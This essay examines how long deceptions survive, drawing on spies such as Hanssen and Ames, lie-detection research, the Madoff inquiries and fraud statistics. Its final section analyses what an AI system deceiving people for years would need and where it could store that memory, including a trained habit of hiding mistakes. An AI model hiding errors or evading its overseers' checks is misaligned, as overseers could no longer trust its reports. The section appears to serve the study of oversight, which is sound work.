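The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, so it underestimates some groups' chances of keeping a secret. If half of all groups never leaked and the other half leaked at 2% per person per year, the average would still be 1%, but 51% of secrets shared by twenty people would last ten years, instead of 13%. A deceiver who chooses his accomplices well can therefore do much better than the table suggests.

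John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, spied for the Soviet Union from the 1960s until 1985 and recruited a friend, his brother and his son Michael. As Wilder recounts, his ex-wife, his daughter and his daughter's husband also knew. Walker paid his ex-wife to keep quiet, and she called the FBI after the payments stopped. His daughter called separately, during a custody dispute in which her husband had threatened to reveal the spying himself. The risk that each of these people would talk changed over the years, and trouble in the family made several of them more likely to do so.

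Walker hid from his ex-wife that he had recruited Michael, which left her without her best reason to protect Walker. She said afterwards that she would never have reported him if she had known.

### Grimes's model of large conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to argue that conspiracies of a thousand or more people soon become untenable. According to the results Schneier relays in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a faked moon landing would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years, and a hidden cure for cancer within 3.2 years.

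The result depends on q, which Grimes estimated from real secrets that had come out. His lowest estimate came from PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted about 30,000 people over six years and calculated that such a secret would have an even chance of lasting that long if there were about four leaks per million people per year.

At that rate, a thousand people would have a 4% chance of exposure in ten years. Grimes got his limit of roughly a thousand people by treating 5% as the highest acceptable risk of exposure. He estimated that another of his cases, a scandal over FBI forensic evidence, involved 500 people and stayed secret for six years, which gives a rate sixty times higher. At that higher rate, a thousand people would have an 89% chance of exposure in ten years, and the model doesn't determine which rate applies.

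In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen calls the study seriously flawed in multiple ways. He also points out that nobody knows how many conspiracies succeed. Counting undetected spies poses the same problem. A q estimated only from exposed secrets will probably be too high. But Grimes's q may also be too low, because the 30,000 people he counted for PRISM were roughly the whole workforce of the National Security Agency, and most of them presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, the true q would be about a hundred times his figure.

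These errors bias the result in opposite directions, and we can't learn much from either about a spy's wife or handler. The formula helps explain why adding people is dangerous, but we can't use it to predict how long a particular secret will last.

### Hanssen's anonymity

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, refused to give his name even to the officers who paid him. He began in November 1979 by delivering a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2003), he told the GRU only that he was an FBI agent. When he volunteered to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, in October 1985, he called himself Ramon Garcia and didn't mention his earlier work for the GRU.

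Hanssen knew that KGB officers sometimes changed sides, and that one might sell his name. His first letter to the KGB, quoted in the FBI's *Hanssen affidavit* of 2001, identified three officers who were secretly working for the Americans. The KGB already had their names from Aldrich Ames, and two were later executed. In November 2000 Hanssen wrote that hiding his identity had been his "best protection against betrayal by someone like me".

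Hanssen couldn't control how many people in Moscow knew about him, but he could limit what they knew, and the arithmetic supports doing so. The affidavit names five KGB men who knew about the operation, including the service's chairman, and in 1989 the KGB gave several officers medals for their work on it. If ten officers had known who he was from 1985 to 2000, at a q of 1% his name would have had only a 22% chance of staying secret.

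He also refused to meet the KGB. A trip abroad would have meant answering questions from family, friends and the government, and he considered foreign travel a classic sign of a spy. Instead they used dead drops, hiding places where one side leaves a package for the other to collect. Hanssen chose the first one, under a footbridge in a Virginia park. A strip of white tape on a signpost showed that a package was ready or that someone had collected it.

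He proposed a simple code for dates. The sender would add six to the month, day and hour, and the recipient would subtract six, so "September 9" meant March 3. He told the KGB he wanted no specialised spy techniques.

Even this caused trouble. In July 1986 the KGB left a package under the wrong corner of the bridge. Hanssen couldn't find it, so he arranged to telephone an officer called Aleksandr Fefelov on August 18. Fefelov proposed "February thirteenth" at one in the afternoon, and on a recording of the call Hanssen whispers "Six . . . Six" as he works it out. The exchange was due at seven the next morning, August 19. Fefelov had added six to the month and the hour but subtracted six from the day. Hanssen had already asked "Tomorrow morning?", which probably saved them from another missed exchange.

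In May 1988 a KGB officer reached the site three minutes late and saw a man apparently take down the signal and drive away. In a letter that July, Hanssen said he had found the site empty and had possibly got the time wrong, because "I work from memory". He added that he had to fit his excuses around his flights, his work and his wife without leaving a pattern of absences. He had to remember almost nothing for his cover story, since he really was an FBI agent, but he did have to remember his appointments.

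### The years when he stopped

Hanssen spied in 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. Wilder counts nine years of espionage in a span of 21.

Hanssen first stopped spying because his wife, Bonnie, found him in the basement reading a message from the GRU. He played down what he had done and, by his own account, confessed to a priest, who suggested that he give the money to charity. He stopped again in December 1991. He said guilt made him stop, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General doubts this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new hunt for a spy.

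During a pause, nobody could catch him at a dead drop, but people who already knew something could still report it. In 1990 Bonnie found $5,000 in his dresser drawer. Her brother, Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard about the cash and reported it to a supervisor, along with other things that worried him. The supervisor dismissed his concerns.

Hanssen also broke his own rules. He had kept the two Russian services from connecting his separate careers as a spy, but in July 1993 he walked up to a GRU officer in the garage of the man's apartment building and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia. The officer refused his package. The Russians apparently thought the FBI had sent him to provoke them, and protested to the American government. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen, who followed its progress on the FBI's own computers.

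### How the FBI identified Hanssen

For much of the 1990s the FBI looked for the spy in the wrong agency. It became convinced that a particular CIA officer was the spy, and later had to exonerate him. In 2000 it instead sought out former Russian intelligence officers who might sell information. In an interview in LAist's *Robert Hanssen a Brief History*, a Mr Boghardt said the FBI paid one of them $7 million for the KGB's file on its American source, which didn't include Hanssen's name.

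The file contained a recording of the August 1986 telephone call and a plastic bag that Hanssen had wrapped around a package. Time's *The FBI Spy* reported that laboratory staff lifted two fingerprints from a piece of the bag and compared them with every set in the FBI's personnel records. They matched Hanssen's. He couldn't influence this independent check, because his employer had his fingerprints on file.

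Two analysts who had worked with Hanssen for years recognised his voice. One colleague remembered him using a crude quotation from General Patton that also appeared in the letters to the KGB. The FBI could also compare the letters with his career. When the spy told the KGB in May 1990 that a promotion would mean more travel, Hanssen had just joined a unit that inspected field offices around the country. He was also living less than five minutes' walk from the footbridge when the spy chose it.

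Hanssen hid his name from the KGB, but he left his voice, fingerprints and favourite quotations in its records, so the file could identify him even if nobody in Moscow knew who he was. His anonymity still delayed his capture, because a defector who had seen only his alias couldn't name him. But it only partly explains how he lasted twenty years. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General says he was no "master spy" and attributes much of his success to the FBI's poor security.

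The FBI arrested him on February 18, 2001, after he left a package at a dead drop. He was two months from retirement.

### Fuchs's "controlled schizophrenia"

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb from the early 1940s until 1949. He worked at Los Alamos during the war and then at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. In January 1950 he dictated a confession to William Skardon, an interrogator from the British security service MI5.

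Fuchs said he had used Marxist philosophy to set up two compartments in his mind. In one he made friends and was the kind of man he wanted to be. He expected the other to stop him if he came close to giving himself away. "I could forget the other compartment and still rely on it," he said. Looking back, he called this "controlled schizophrenia", using the word in its popular but mistaken sense of a split personality.

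Two completely separate compartments couldn't have worked as Fuchs described. To notice that a friend's question was dangerous, he had to recognise that it was connected to the secret, so he needed access to at least some of the secret while he was being friendly. A simple rule like "be careful whenever anyone mentions Russia or asks where I was on Saturday" would produce the same behaviour.

We can't tell from his confession whether that is what happened. Codebreakers had identified him from wartime Soviet cables, but MI5 didn't want to reveal this in court, so it needed him to confess. Skardon spent weeks winning his trust, and Fuchs seems to have hoped he could stay at Harwell. He had also deceived friends there for years, and describing his mind as divided allowed him to say that his affection for them had been genuine.

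Even an honest confession from Fuchs would be weak evidence about how his mind worked, because people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Fuchs was explaining far more complicated behaviour in retrospect.

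Better evidence comes from people whose minds seem much more divided than his. Patients with dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder, often report that one identity can't remember what another has done. In 2012 Rafaële Huntjens and two colleagues tested this with a key-press task similar to those used in research on lying. The patients' response times showed that they recognised personal details belonging to an identity they said they couldn't remember. The group was small, but the result suggests that people can sincerely report a memory barrier that doesn't show up in testing.

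### How often people think about their secrets

If Fuchs could forget his secret for long periods, he was unusual. In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), Michael Slepian, Jinseok Chun and Malia Mason reported ten studies covering more than 13,000 secrets, such as affairs, debts and hidden ambitions. They asked people how often they had hidden a secret during a conversation, and how often their minds had wandered to it when they didn't need to hide it.

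People's minds wandered to their secrets about twice as often as they had to conceal them. Those who thought about a secret more tended to report lower well-being. Among people who thought about their secrets equally often, how often they hid them made little difference to well-being.

This fits Rocha, who seldom had to lie outright but complained of constant tension. It suggests that a deceiver who avoids almost all awkward conversations may still find the secret tiring, because he keeps thinking about it the rest of the time.

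These results may not apply to spies. The studies relied on people's own reports of how often a thought came to mind, and unhappy people may dwell more on everything, including their secrets. Most participants probably also risked less than a spy, who may face life imprisonment. A spy who passes documents every week also has more to conceal than someone who once had an affair.

Trying hard not to think about a secret may not help either. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. They kept ringing it, and when they were later allowed to think about the bear, they did so more than people who hadn't first tried to suppress the thought. A deceiver is probably better off giving his attention to something else, such as a demanding job like the one Fuchs had.

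### Strain and false identities

According to Wilder, some people find a double life exciting and others draining. Hanssen apparently found it both. He called espionage an "addiction", but he also wrote to the KGB in 2000 about "a long and lonely time" and said that breaks in communication were the most stressful part. He hid his identity from the KGB and his spying from his colleagues, which left him almost nobody to talk to. Cherkasov instead risked exposure by writing candidly to a romantic partner.

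Wilder's account draws partly on psychological research with more than forty imprisoned American spies. Many captured spies have told investigators they had been certain they were too skilled to be caught, so their descriptions of their own abilities may be unreliable.

An undercover officer has a harder job than an insider like Hanssen, because he has to behave like someone else all day. Brookings' *Inside the Mind of the Spy* describes agents who infiltrate extremist groups and have to seem cruel or gullible while remembering that they are neither. One compared the experience to solitary confinement in his own skull. Another, a deeply religious man, had to cheer with his targets at a video of people jumping from the burning World Trade Center. He stayed calm by noticing that some of them were praying.

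This is a single anecdote from an opinion article, but it shows a different arrangement from the one Fuchs described. The agent remembered his real beliefs while he played the part, and relied on them to get through it.

Some undercover officers slip back into a false identity when they are no longer working under it. An officer might take on a drug dealer's mannerisms at home, for example. The psychologist Michel Girodo and two colleagues published a paper on this problem in 2002. In earlier research, Girodo found that agents with more undercover assignments reported more drug, alcohol and disciplinary problems. The work may cause these problems, but supervisors may also give the most assignments to people who enjoy risk, and such people might drink more in any job.

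Mark Kennedy's case is similarly hard to interpret. He was a British police officer who lived among environmental activists as Mark Stone for about seven years. After leaving the police in 2010, he went back to the activists, still calling himself Stone. It looks as if he couldn't give up the identity, but he also had friends and a partner there, and activists suspected he was now working for a private security firm. They exposed him that October, after his partner found a passport in his real name.

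### Believing one's own lies

A deceiver who believed his own story wouldn't need a compartment for the truth. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes what he is saying shows no nervousness and doesn't have to hold back the truth. If he is found out, people may also punish him less for a mistake than for a lie.

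Their idea of self-deception is fairly modest, because it doesn't require anyone to hold two contradictory beliefs. A man whose business is failing can avoid opening the accounts, explain away the bad months and remember the good ones. He then has a false belief that suits him, and may never have learned the truth.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that this isn't self-deception, because self-deception requires both an accurate and an inaccurate representation in the same mind, and a man who never opens the accounts may have only the inaccurate one. The disagreement is partly about how to define the word, but it matters for anyone keeping up a long deception, because he can avoid dangerous questions only if his mind still stores the truth somewhere.

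Other critics doubted that the benefit was large enough, because people are poor at spotting lies and a liar gains little by hiding signs that his listeners would miss anyway. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most experiments use trivial lies told to strangers who can't ask questions. Friends and relatives who can question a liar for years might do better. That is reasonable, though Rocha's and Hanssen's colleagues had years to notice their deception and didn't.

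Later experiments support part of the theory. In 2017 Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel paid people to write persuasively about a man they had watched on video. Those with a reason to praise or criticise him tended to choose what they watched to suit that aim and to believe what they wrote, and this made them more convincing. In 2019 Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele found that people became more confident about their own test results if they knew they could earn money by impressing others, and that the extra confidence helped them impress others.

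These beliefs were about a stranger's character and the participants' own ability, and it is easy to be honestly wrong about both. Hanssen's dead drops, like Montes's meetings, would have kept reminding him that he was a spy, but he could more easily deceive himself about why he was doing it. In a statement that Wilder quotes, he said he felt he had played a small part in bringing down the Soviet Union, though he had given its intelligence service thousands of pages of American secrets in return for cash and diamonds. If he believed this, it may have eased his conscience.

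## Why weak cover stories survive, and what ends them

How coherent a cover story has to be depends on how often anyone checks it. Hanssen never had to explain the cash that his brother-in-law reported in 1990, because the FBI supervisor who heard about it took no action. We don't know whether Hanssen had a good explanation ready.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose other people get k chances a year to check a deceiver's story. A chance might be a bank statement in the post, or a dinner guest who once worked for the deceiver's supposed employer. People take each chance with probability c, and a check exposes the lie with probability d. Each chance then ends the deception with probability cd, so the story survives T years with probability (1 − cd)^(kT).

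The table shows the chance of surviving twenty years with ten chances to check each year. All the inputs are made up for illustration.

| Share of chances people take (c) | Weak story (d = 0.5) | Better story (d = 0.1) | Excellent story (d = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 20% | practically nil | 2% | 67% |

A story that fails half of all checks has a 37% chance of lasting twenty years if people take one in a hundred of their opportunities to check it, and almost no chance if they take one in five. Its chance of lasting depends only on the product of c, the share of opportunities people take, and d, the share of checks the story fails, which is why 37% appears twice. If colleagues check five times as often, each check must be a fifth as likely to expose the story for it to have the same chance of lasting.

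Even observant colleagues can leave c low, because someone has to report what they notice and someone else has to investigate the report. If half of them notice something odd, a fifth of those report it, and whoever hears the reports looks into one in ten, then c is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. A deceiver can therefore stay in the top row of the table even when the whole office is talking about their odd behavior.

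The formula assumes that no check affects the next one, which is often wrong. Someone who finds one discrepancy may start looking for others, which raises c. But people may trust a deceiver more after he passes a check, which lowers c.

### How well people judge lies

Watching someone tell a story is a poor way to check it. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers in which 24,483 people judged, without special equipment, whether others were lying. These judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They accepted 61% of the true statements but recognised only 47% of the lies.

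A listener with that record would do a great deal of harm in an ordinary office. Suppose he hears 2,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. He would correctly accuse 47 liars and wrongly accuse 741 honest people. If he believed everyone, he would make only 100 mistakes. (In most of the experiments about half the statements were lies, so a real listener would probably accuse fewer people than this.)

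Von Hippel and Trivers's objection applies here, since most of the judges were watching strangers and couldn't question them. But researchers who combine many behavioural signs statistically can classify nearly 70% of statements correctly, so liars do show signs of lying that their listeners mostly fail to use.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argued in his 2014 account of truth-default theory that people normally believe what they hear, without considering whether it is true, until something makes them suspicious. Suspicion could come from an obvious motive to lie, a nervous manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Believing people is usually sensible, since most statements are honest, but it leaves the occasional liar fairly safe from detection.

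In a 2002 study, Levine and his colleagues asked students how they had found out about a lie someone told them. Most had learned of it later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Only about 2% had relied purely on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. The students could only describe lies they had discovered, but the result suggests that a deceiver is more likely to be exposed by people who know him than by his own manner.

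The psychologist Chris Street proposed in 2015 that listeners make an informed guess rather than believing automatically. If they learn little from a speaker's behaviour, they rely on what usually happens in that situation, so someone who expects lies will start out disbelieving. He and a colleague also found that people leaned less towards belief when they could say they were unsure, which suggests that some of the apparent trust in earlier experiments came from forcing people to choose.

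This is hard to settle by experiment, because asking participants "Is this person lying?" raises the suspicion that Levine says is normally absent. Both theories predict that colleagues in an ordinary office will believe a deceiver. They differ more about what happens once people have reason to think there is a liar among them.

### Whether liars contradict themselves

When people do become suspicious, they tend to look for contradictions. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, a review of research on testimony, reports that people cite inconsistency more often than any other reason for disbelieving someone. If liars contradicted themselves more than honest people do, every retelling would make a long deception riskier.

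The evidence that liars contradict themselves more than truth-tellers do is weak. *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2013) reviewed experiments on whether suspects' statements were consistent internally, with their earlier statements, with other suspects' statements and with outside evidence. In ordinary interviews, adult liars were generally at least as consistent as truth-tellers on the first three.

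The usual explanation is that a liar knows he has to keep his story straight, so he remembers what he said last time and repeats it. An honest person thinks back to the event itself, and each time she may recall something new or leave something out.

In one experiment, six pairs of people visited a zoo and six other pairs invented a visit. When interviewers questioned everyone separately, partners who had invented their visit agreed with each other more than partners who had gone. In another experiment, people watched a violent scene, and researchers told half of them to lie to protect the attackers. The researchers then interviewed everyone three times over eleven days. None of the statements they analysed contained a direct contradiction.

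Vredeveldt and colleagues compared how common consistency was among truth-tellers and liars to measure how useful it would be to an investigator. Consistent details were never more than about twice as common among truth-tellers, and in the zoo experiment they were only half as common. By comparison, a witness at a properly run line-up is about 15 times as likely to pick out the suspect if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent. Inconsistency pointed to lying more strongly in a few experiments, but these used artificial tasks or deliberately made the interview harder.

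Unexpected questions also help expose false stories. Pairs who had invented a lunch together agreed about what they did in the restaurant, but contradicted each other more when asked who had finished eating first.

Liars did worst when interviewers had outside evidence and held it back. A thief who doesn't know that the police found his fingerprints on a briefcase may say he never touched it, while an innocent person who moved it has no reason to hide that. In one experiment, police trainees taught this technique correctly told liars from truth-tellers 85% of the time, compared with 56% for untrained colleagues. The agents who questioned Rocha in December 2023 did something similar, showing him one photograph and then a more damaging one.

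Most of the liars were students with little practice, and someone who has kept up a deception for ten years may find consistency easier. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, concludes that familiarity with the event helps both liars and truth-tellers give consistent accounts. But truth-tellers' accounts are also more likely to change when there are long delays before or between interviews, according to *Police Officers' Perceptions of Inconsistency*. So a colleague who notices that a story has changed since 2009 has an innocent explanation for it, and will usually be right to accept it.

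### Five inquiries into Madoff

The SEC, the regulator that investigated Avellino & Bienes in 1992, had plenty of reasons to suspect Madoff and questioned him repeatedly, but it missed the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) is the SEC inspector general's account to a Senate committee of how this happened, given after his staff had searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people.

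Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff. It also knew of two 2001 articles that questioned his steady returns. One complainant submitted three versions of his warning. The last, in October 2005, was called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about thirty reasons for suspicion, including that Madoff claimed to trade more options than seemed possible.

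The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations. The simplest way to detect a Ponzi scheme is to ask an independent party whether the trades took place, and the staff nearly did this several times.

| Inquiry | Independent source | What the SEC's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | The central depository for American shares | Got the depository's records from Madoff |
| First examination of 2004–05 | NASD, the body that oversaw brokers | Drafted a letter but never sent it |
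| Second examination of 2004–05 | A firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity, and did nothing further |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on the date in question, and did nothing further |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | His supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

The examiners said they hadn't sent the first letter because the data would have taken too long to review. Kotz believed that any of these efforts would probably have exposed the fraud if completed properly.

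The SEC took many of its chances to check Madoff, so c in the arithmetic of checking was fairly high. But d was close to zero, because the staff mostly checked Madoff's story by asking Madoff. When they caught him in contradictions, they accepted his explanations, even implausible ones. His records contained thousands of errors, but he had some control over what the examiners saw and could answer their questions himself. He couldn't control what the depository told them or answer on its behalf.

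The two replies that reported no trading are harder to understand, because the staff had the evidence. One problem was that the examiners of 2004–05 suspected a different crime, front-running, in which a broker who knows clients' coming orders trades ahead of them for his own profit. A front-runner makes real trades, so an empty account may have looked like a sign that they had asked the wrong firm. The official who received that reply also didn't share it with the examiners.

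Two SEC offices examined Madoff in 2004–05, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned that he had already handed over the same information. Most of the staff were inexperienced. Kotz found no evidence that anyone had a corrupt connection with Madoff, or that an SEC official's romance with Madoff's niece had affected the work.

Kotz already knew that Madoff was guilty, which made the red flags much easier to recognise. But some private investors had reached the right conclusion before the fraud was exposed, without any power to demand documents. They asked who could be on the other side of so many option trades, couldn't think of anyone, and didn't invest. Their decision was easier than the SEC's, since an investor can avoid a suspicious fund without proving anything.

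When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his firm, and some found this reassuring. Each inquiry he survived gave later investors a reason not to investigate him themselves. The SEC's weak checks may have protected the fraud more than having no checks would have.

### Ames's money

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, paid cash for a $540,000 house and needed to explain where the money came from. He had begun selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, and Moscow paid him about $2.5 million before his arrest in February 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* reports that his betrayals led to the deaths of at least ten intelligence sources.

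The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that Ames, as a cover story, let colleagues believe his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family, and told several of them that she had a share in an inheritance and a business. Ames said he avoided telling this story in front of Rosario or close friends, who would have known it was false, though at least one colleague remembered Rosario being present when he told it.

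He could use the same lie to explain a car, a holiday or a house, and most of the people who could contradict it lived in Bogotá. But anyone who made serious enquiries about the family's finances could have exposed it.

Ames's colleagues in Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989, noticed his spending. Some knew about his trips around Europe and telephone bills of $5,000 a month. One called his spending "blatantly excessive" and said everyone talked about it. The security officer in Rome brought up Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there, but the story about Rosario's family seems to have removed the concern. Nobody put any of this in his personnel or security file.

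Ames had permission to meet a Soviet embassy official, supposedly to recruit him, and used the meetings to hand over documents and collect instructions. CIA officers had to report such contacts. One of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that he wasn't reporting all of them, but she told no senior manager. She would have had to accuse her own boss on the basis of missing paperwork, and Ames was notorious for late paperwork, which gave people an innocent explanation for the gaps.

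Most of these recollections date from after Ames's arrest, when his colleagues knew which details mattered, so some may have remembered being more suspicious than they were.

The CIA had also given Ames a routine polygraph test on May 2, 1986, about a year after he began spying. A polygraph measures physical reactions such as breathing and sweating during questioning. Ames reacted when asked whether a foreign intelligence service had "pitched" him, or tried to recruit him. He said this was because his work involved pitching Soviets, a defector might have told Moscow about him, and he worried someone might approach him in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions, judged him truthful and described him as bright and direct.

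When FBI specialists reviewed the charts in 1993, they thought the examiner had never resolved that reaction. They also saw signs of deception in the man's answers to questions about disclosing secrets. They already knew he was a suspect, which may have influenced their reading. But the examiner, like the SEC's staff, had dealt with a warning sign by asking the suspect to explain it.

By late 1986 the CIA knew it faced a disaster. A senior counterintelligence officer listed 45 Soviet and East European cases that had failed or were showing problems. The agency assigned four people to the problem, two of whom had already retired. They didn't draw up a formal list of suspects or investigate particular individuals.

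Investigators had other explanations to consider. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, had betrayed some of the sources before fleeing to the Soviet Union. A Marine guard at the Moscow embassy had confessed to a relationship with the KGB, and investigators spent months trying to find out whether he had let its officers into the building. The KGB also spread stories blaming Howard and used sources it had already arrested to make it look as if they were safe. Ames's cover story only had to explain his money, because there were already other explanations for the dead agents.

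A presidential advisory board that reviewed the Howard case blamed the inability of Ames's division to "think the unthinkable", that one of its own officers could be a spy. This fits Levine's theory better than Street's, since the losses should have made people in the division more suspicious of one another. Street could reply that they still thought betrayal by a colleague was very rare, and that each of them was almost certainly right to trust any particular colleague.

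In November 1989, after he had come home and bought his house, a colleague told the CIA's counterintelligence staff that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator found that the house had no mortgage and that Ames had made some large cash transactions, but the inquiry moved slowly. When the agency asked an officer in Bogotá about Rosario's family, he reported that they were wealthy. In April 1991 Ames took another polygraph test, which he passed after a second session.

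CIA investigators made the decisive comparison in 1992, when they checked the dates of Ames's bank deposits against the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat in Washington. The deposits often came shortly after the lunches. Ames had split his cash into amounts under $10,000 so that the bank wouldn't have to report them, but the bank still had a record of each deposit. He had supplied some of the lunch dates himself, in the reports he filed to make the meetings look legitimate.

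### Warning signs and employers' responses

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out a model in 2015 that describes cases like this one. They called it the critical path, and published it in the CIA journal that later carried Wilder's article. In their account, insiders typically reach a harmful act through an accumulation of four things:

- **Predispositions**, such as a history of breaking rules or trouble getting on with others.
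- **Stressors**, such as debt, divorce or a missed promotion.
- **Concerning behaviour** that other people can see, such as unexplained wealth or security violations.
- **A problematic response by the employer**, which may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or make the person angrier.

Ames fits nearly all of this. He had a long record of drinking, and he was short of money during a divorce when he first sold secrets. A supervisor in Rome recalled that he was drunk about three times a week. After an embassy reception in 1987, he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. Ames remembered his boss coming to his office to counsel him "in an almost sheepish way". The CIA later extended his posting by a year.

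The fourth item makes the model useful for explaining why deceptions last. Noticing a colleague's behaviour leads to a check only if the employer has some way of acting on it. If the employer responds to every report with an awkward conversation, staff will also learn not to make them.

But Shaw and Sellers studied people who had already done harm. Plenty of employees drink, get divorced and resent their managers without betraying anyone, and their study can't show what share of such people go on to do harm. The model is more useful for deciding whom to talk to than whom to accuse. It would also have been less help with Montes, who won awards and spent modestly, although one colleague did report her.

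### How workplace frauds end

Fraud investigators have collected far more cases than spy-hunters have. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 workplace frauds that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted twelve months.

We can compare these durations with what we would expect if every fraud ran the same risk of exposure each month. If half ended within the first year, half of the rest would end in the second, and so on.

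| How long the fraud lasted | ACFE's cases | Constant risk, 12-month median |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | 29% |
| 7 to 12 months | 23% | 21% |
| Second year | 22% | 25% |
| Third to fifth year | 17% | 22% |
| Over five years | 5% | 3% |

The simple formula fits fairly well, though there are more very short and very long frauds than it predicts. We would expect this if some frauds were much easier to find than others. The clumsy ones end early, and those that last five years tend to have a low risk of discovery each month. As with spies, nobody can count the frauds that investigators never found.

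Among the spies in Herbig's study who passed information, 36% lasted at least five years. The two samples are very different, but part of the gap may come from how many chances other people have to check. When a thief leaves an account short, customers, suppliers and tax officials may all have reason to ask about it. A spy who copies a document leaves the original in the safe, so there is no missing document to prompt questions.

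Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of twelve months, compared with eight for those found by reconciling accounts and seven for those found by automated monitoring. This doesn't prove that monitoring is faster, because it may be better at catching the kinds of fraud that show up early.

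ACFE asked investigators about twenty warning signs that colleagues could have noticed, and 84% of these fraudsters had shown at least one. The most common was living beyond their means, at 39%. However, the investigators were answering after the event, and nobody asked how many honest employees in the same offices showed the same signs, such as debt or divorce.

Some of the warning signs probably helped the frauds to last. Frauds by offenders who bullied others, refused to share duties or refused to take holidays were among the longest, with median durations of 18 months or more. All three habits make it harder for a colleague to look at the books, as Crundwell's control of the mail did in Dixon.

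Seniority has a similar effect. The median fraud lasted 8 months when committed by ordinary employees, 14 months by managers, and 23 months by owners and executives. Senior people can probably hide a fraud more skilfully, which lowers d, and fewer people are in a position to question them, which lowers c.

Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions, such as a hotline, found frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines probably have better controls of other kinds, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference. But a hotline gives someone like Ames's subordinate in Rome a way to report a discrepancy without going through the boss she suspects.

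## Where a machine could keep the memory a long deception needs

Madoff's fraud lasted partly because he was determined to continue it, his firm's computer recorded what each client's statement had said, his staff knew roughly which records an auditor might ask for, and they all gave the same account. Rocha managed with less because he gave everyone the same denial and had almost nothing to record.

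An AI system that deceived people for years would have similar requirements:

- a lasting aim or habit, so that it goes on deceiving from one month to the next
- a record of what it has claimed to whom, if it tells people different things or keeps adding to the story
- a way to recognise when someone could check a claim
- agreement among all the people and machines that share the secret

The first item includes "aim or habit" because a deception doesn't always need a purpose. An employee who has learned to leave bad news out of his reports can mislead his boss for years without planning to.

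A human deceiver can remember all four if the story is small enough. An AI system can store them in several places, each of which loses information in a different way.

### Four kinds of storage

A language model, the neural network behind a chatbot, consists mainly of a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces the output its developer wants. The developer then usually stops changing them and runs many copies of the model at once. Each running copy, with its own conversation or task, is called an instance. Two people talking to the same chatbot at once are using two instances with identical weights, and neither instance can access the other's conversation.

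An instance works from its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Several current models can hold about a million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750,000 English words. Cherkasov's written legend would take up less than half a percent of that.

Some systems have persistent memory, meaning notes or stored data that a later session can read. An AI system working in a company may also be able to open and change ordinary emails, spreadsheets and code.

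| Place | What it can hold | Which instances can use it | How the information can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Habits, general knowledge, and facts that came up often in training | Every instance of that model | The developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Context window | The exact words of the current session | One | The session ends, or the software cuts or summarises old text to make room |
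| Persistent memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Those with access to the same notes | Someone deletes them, a summary drops a detail, or a search misses the right note |
| Files and other records | Almost anything, including documents written for people | Those with permission to open them | Someone edits, moves or deletes them, or withdraws the permission |

The weights don't record conversations. If an instance tells a customer on Monday that her parcel has left Rotterdam, the weights are still the same on Tuesday. A developer might train a later model on old conversations, but a detail that appears once among billions of words may well leave no usable trace.

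### Matching the requirements to the storage

A model's weights are the obvious place for a lasting habit. If training happened to reward a model for hiding a certain kind of mistake, every instance could do so from the start of a conversation, without any written plan. Researchers would have to infer the habit from the model's behaviour or from difficult studies of its internal workings, because the weights don't record it in readable words.

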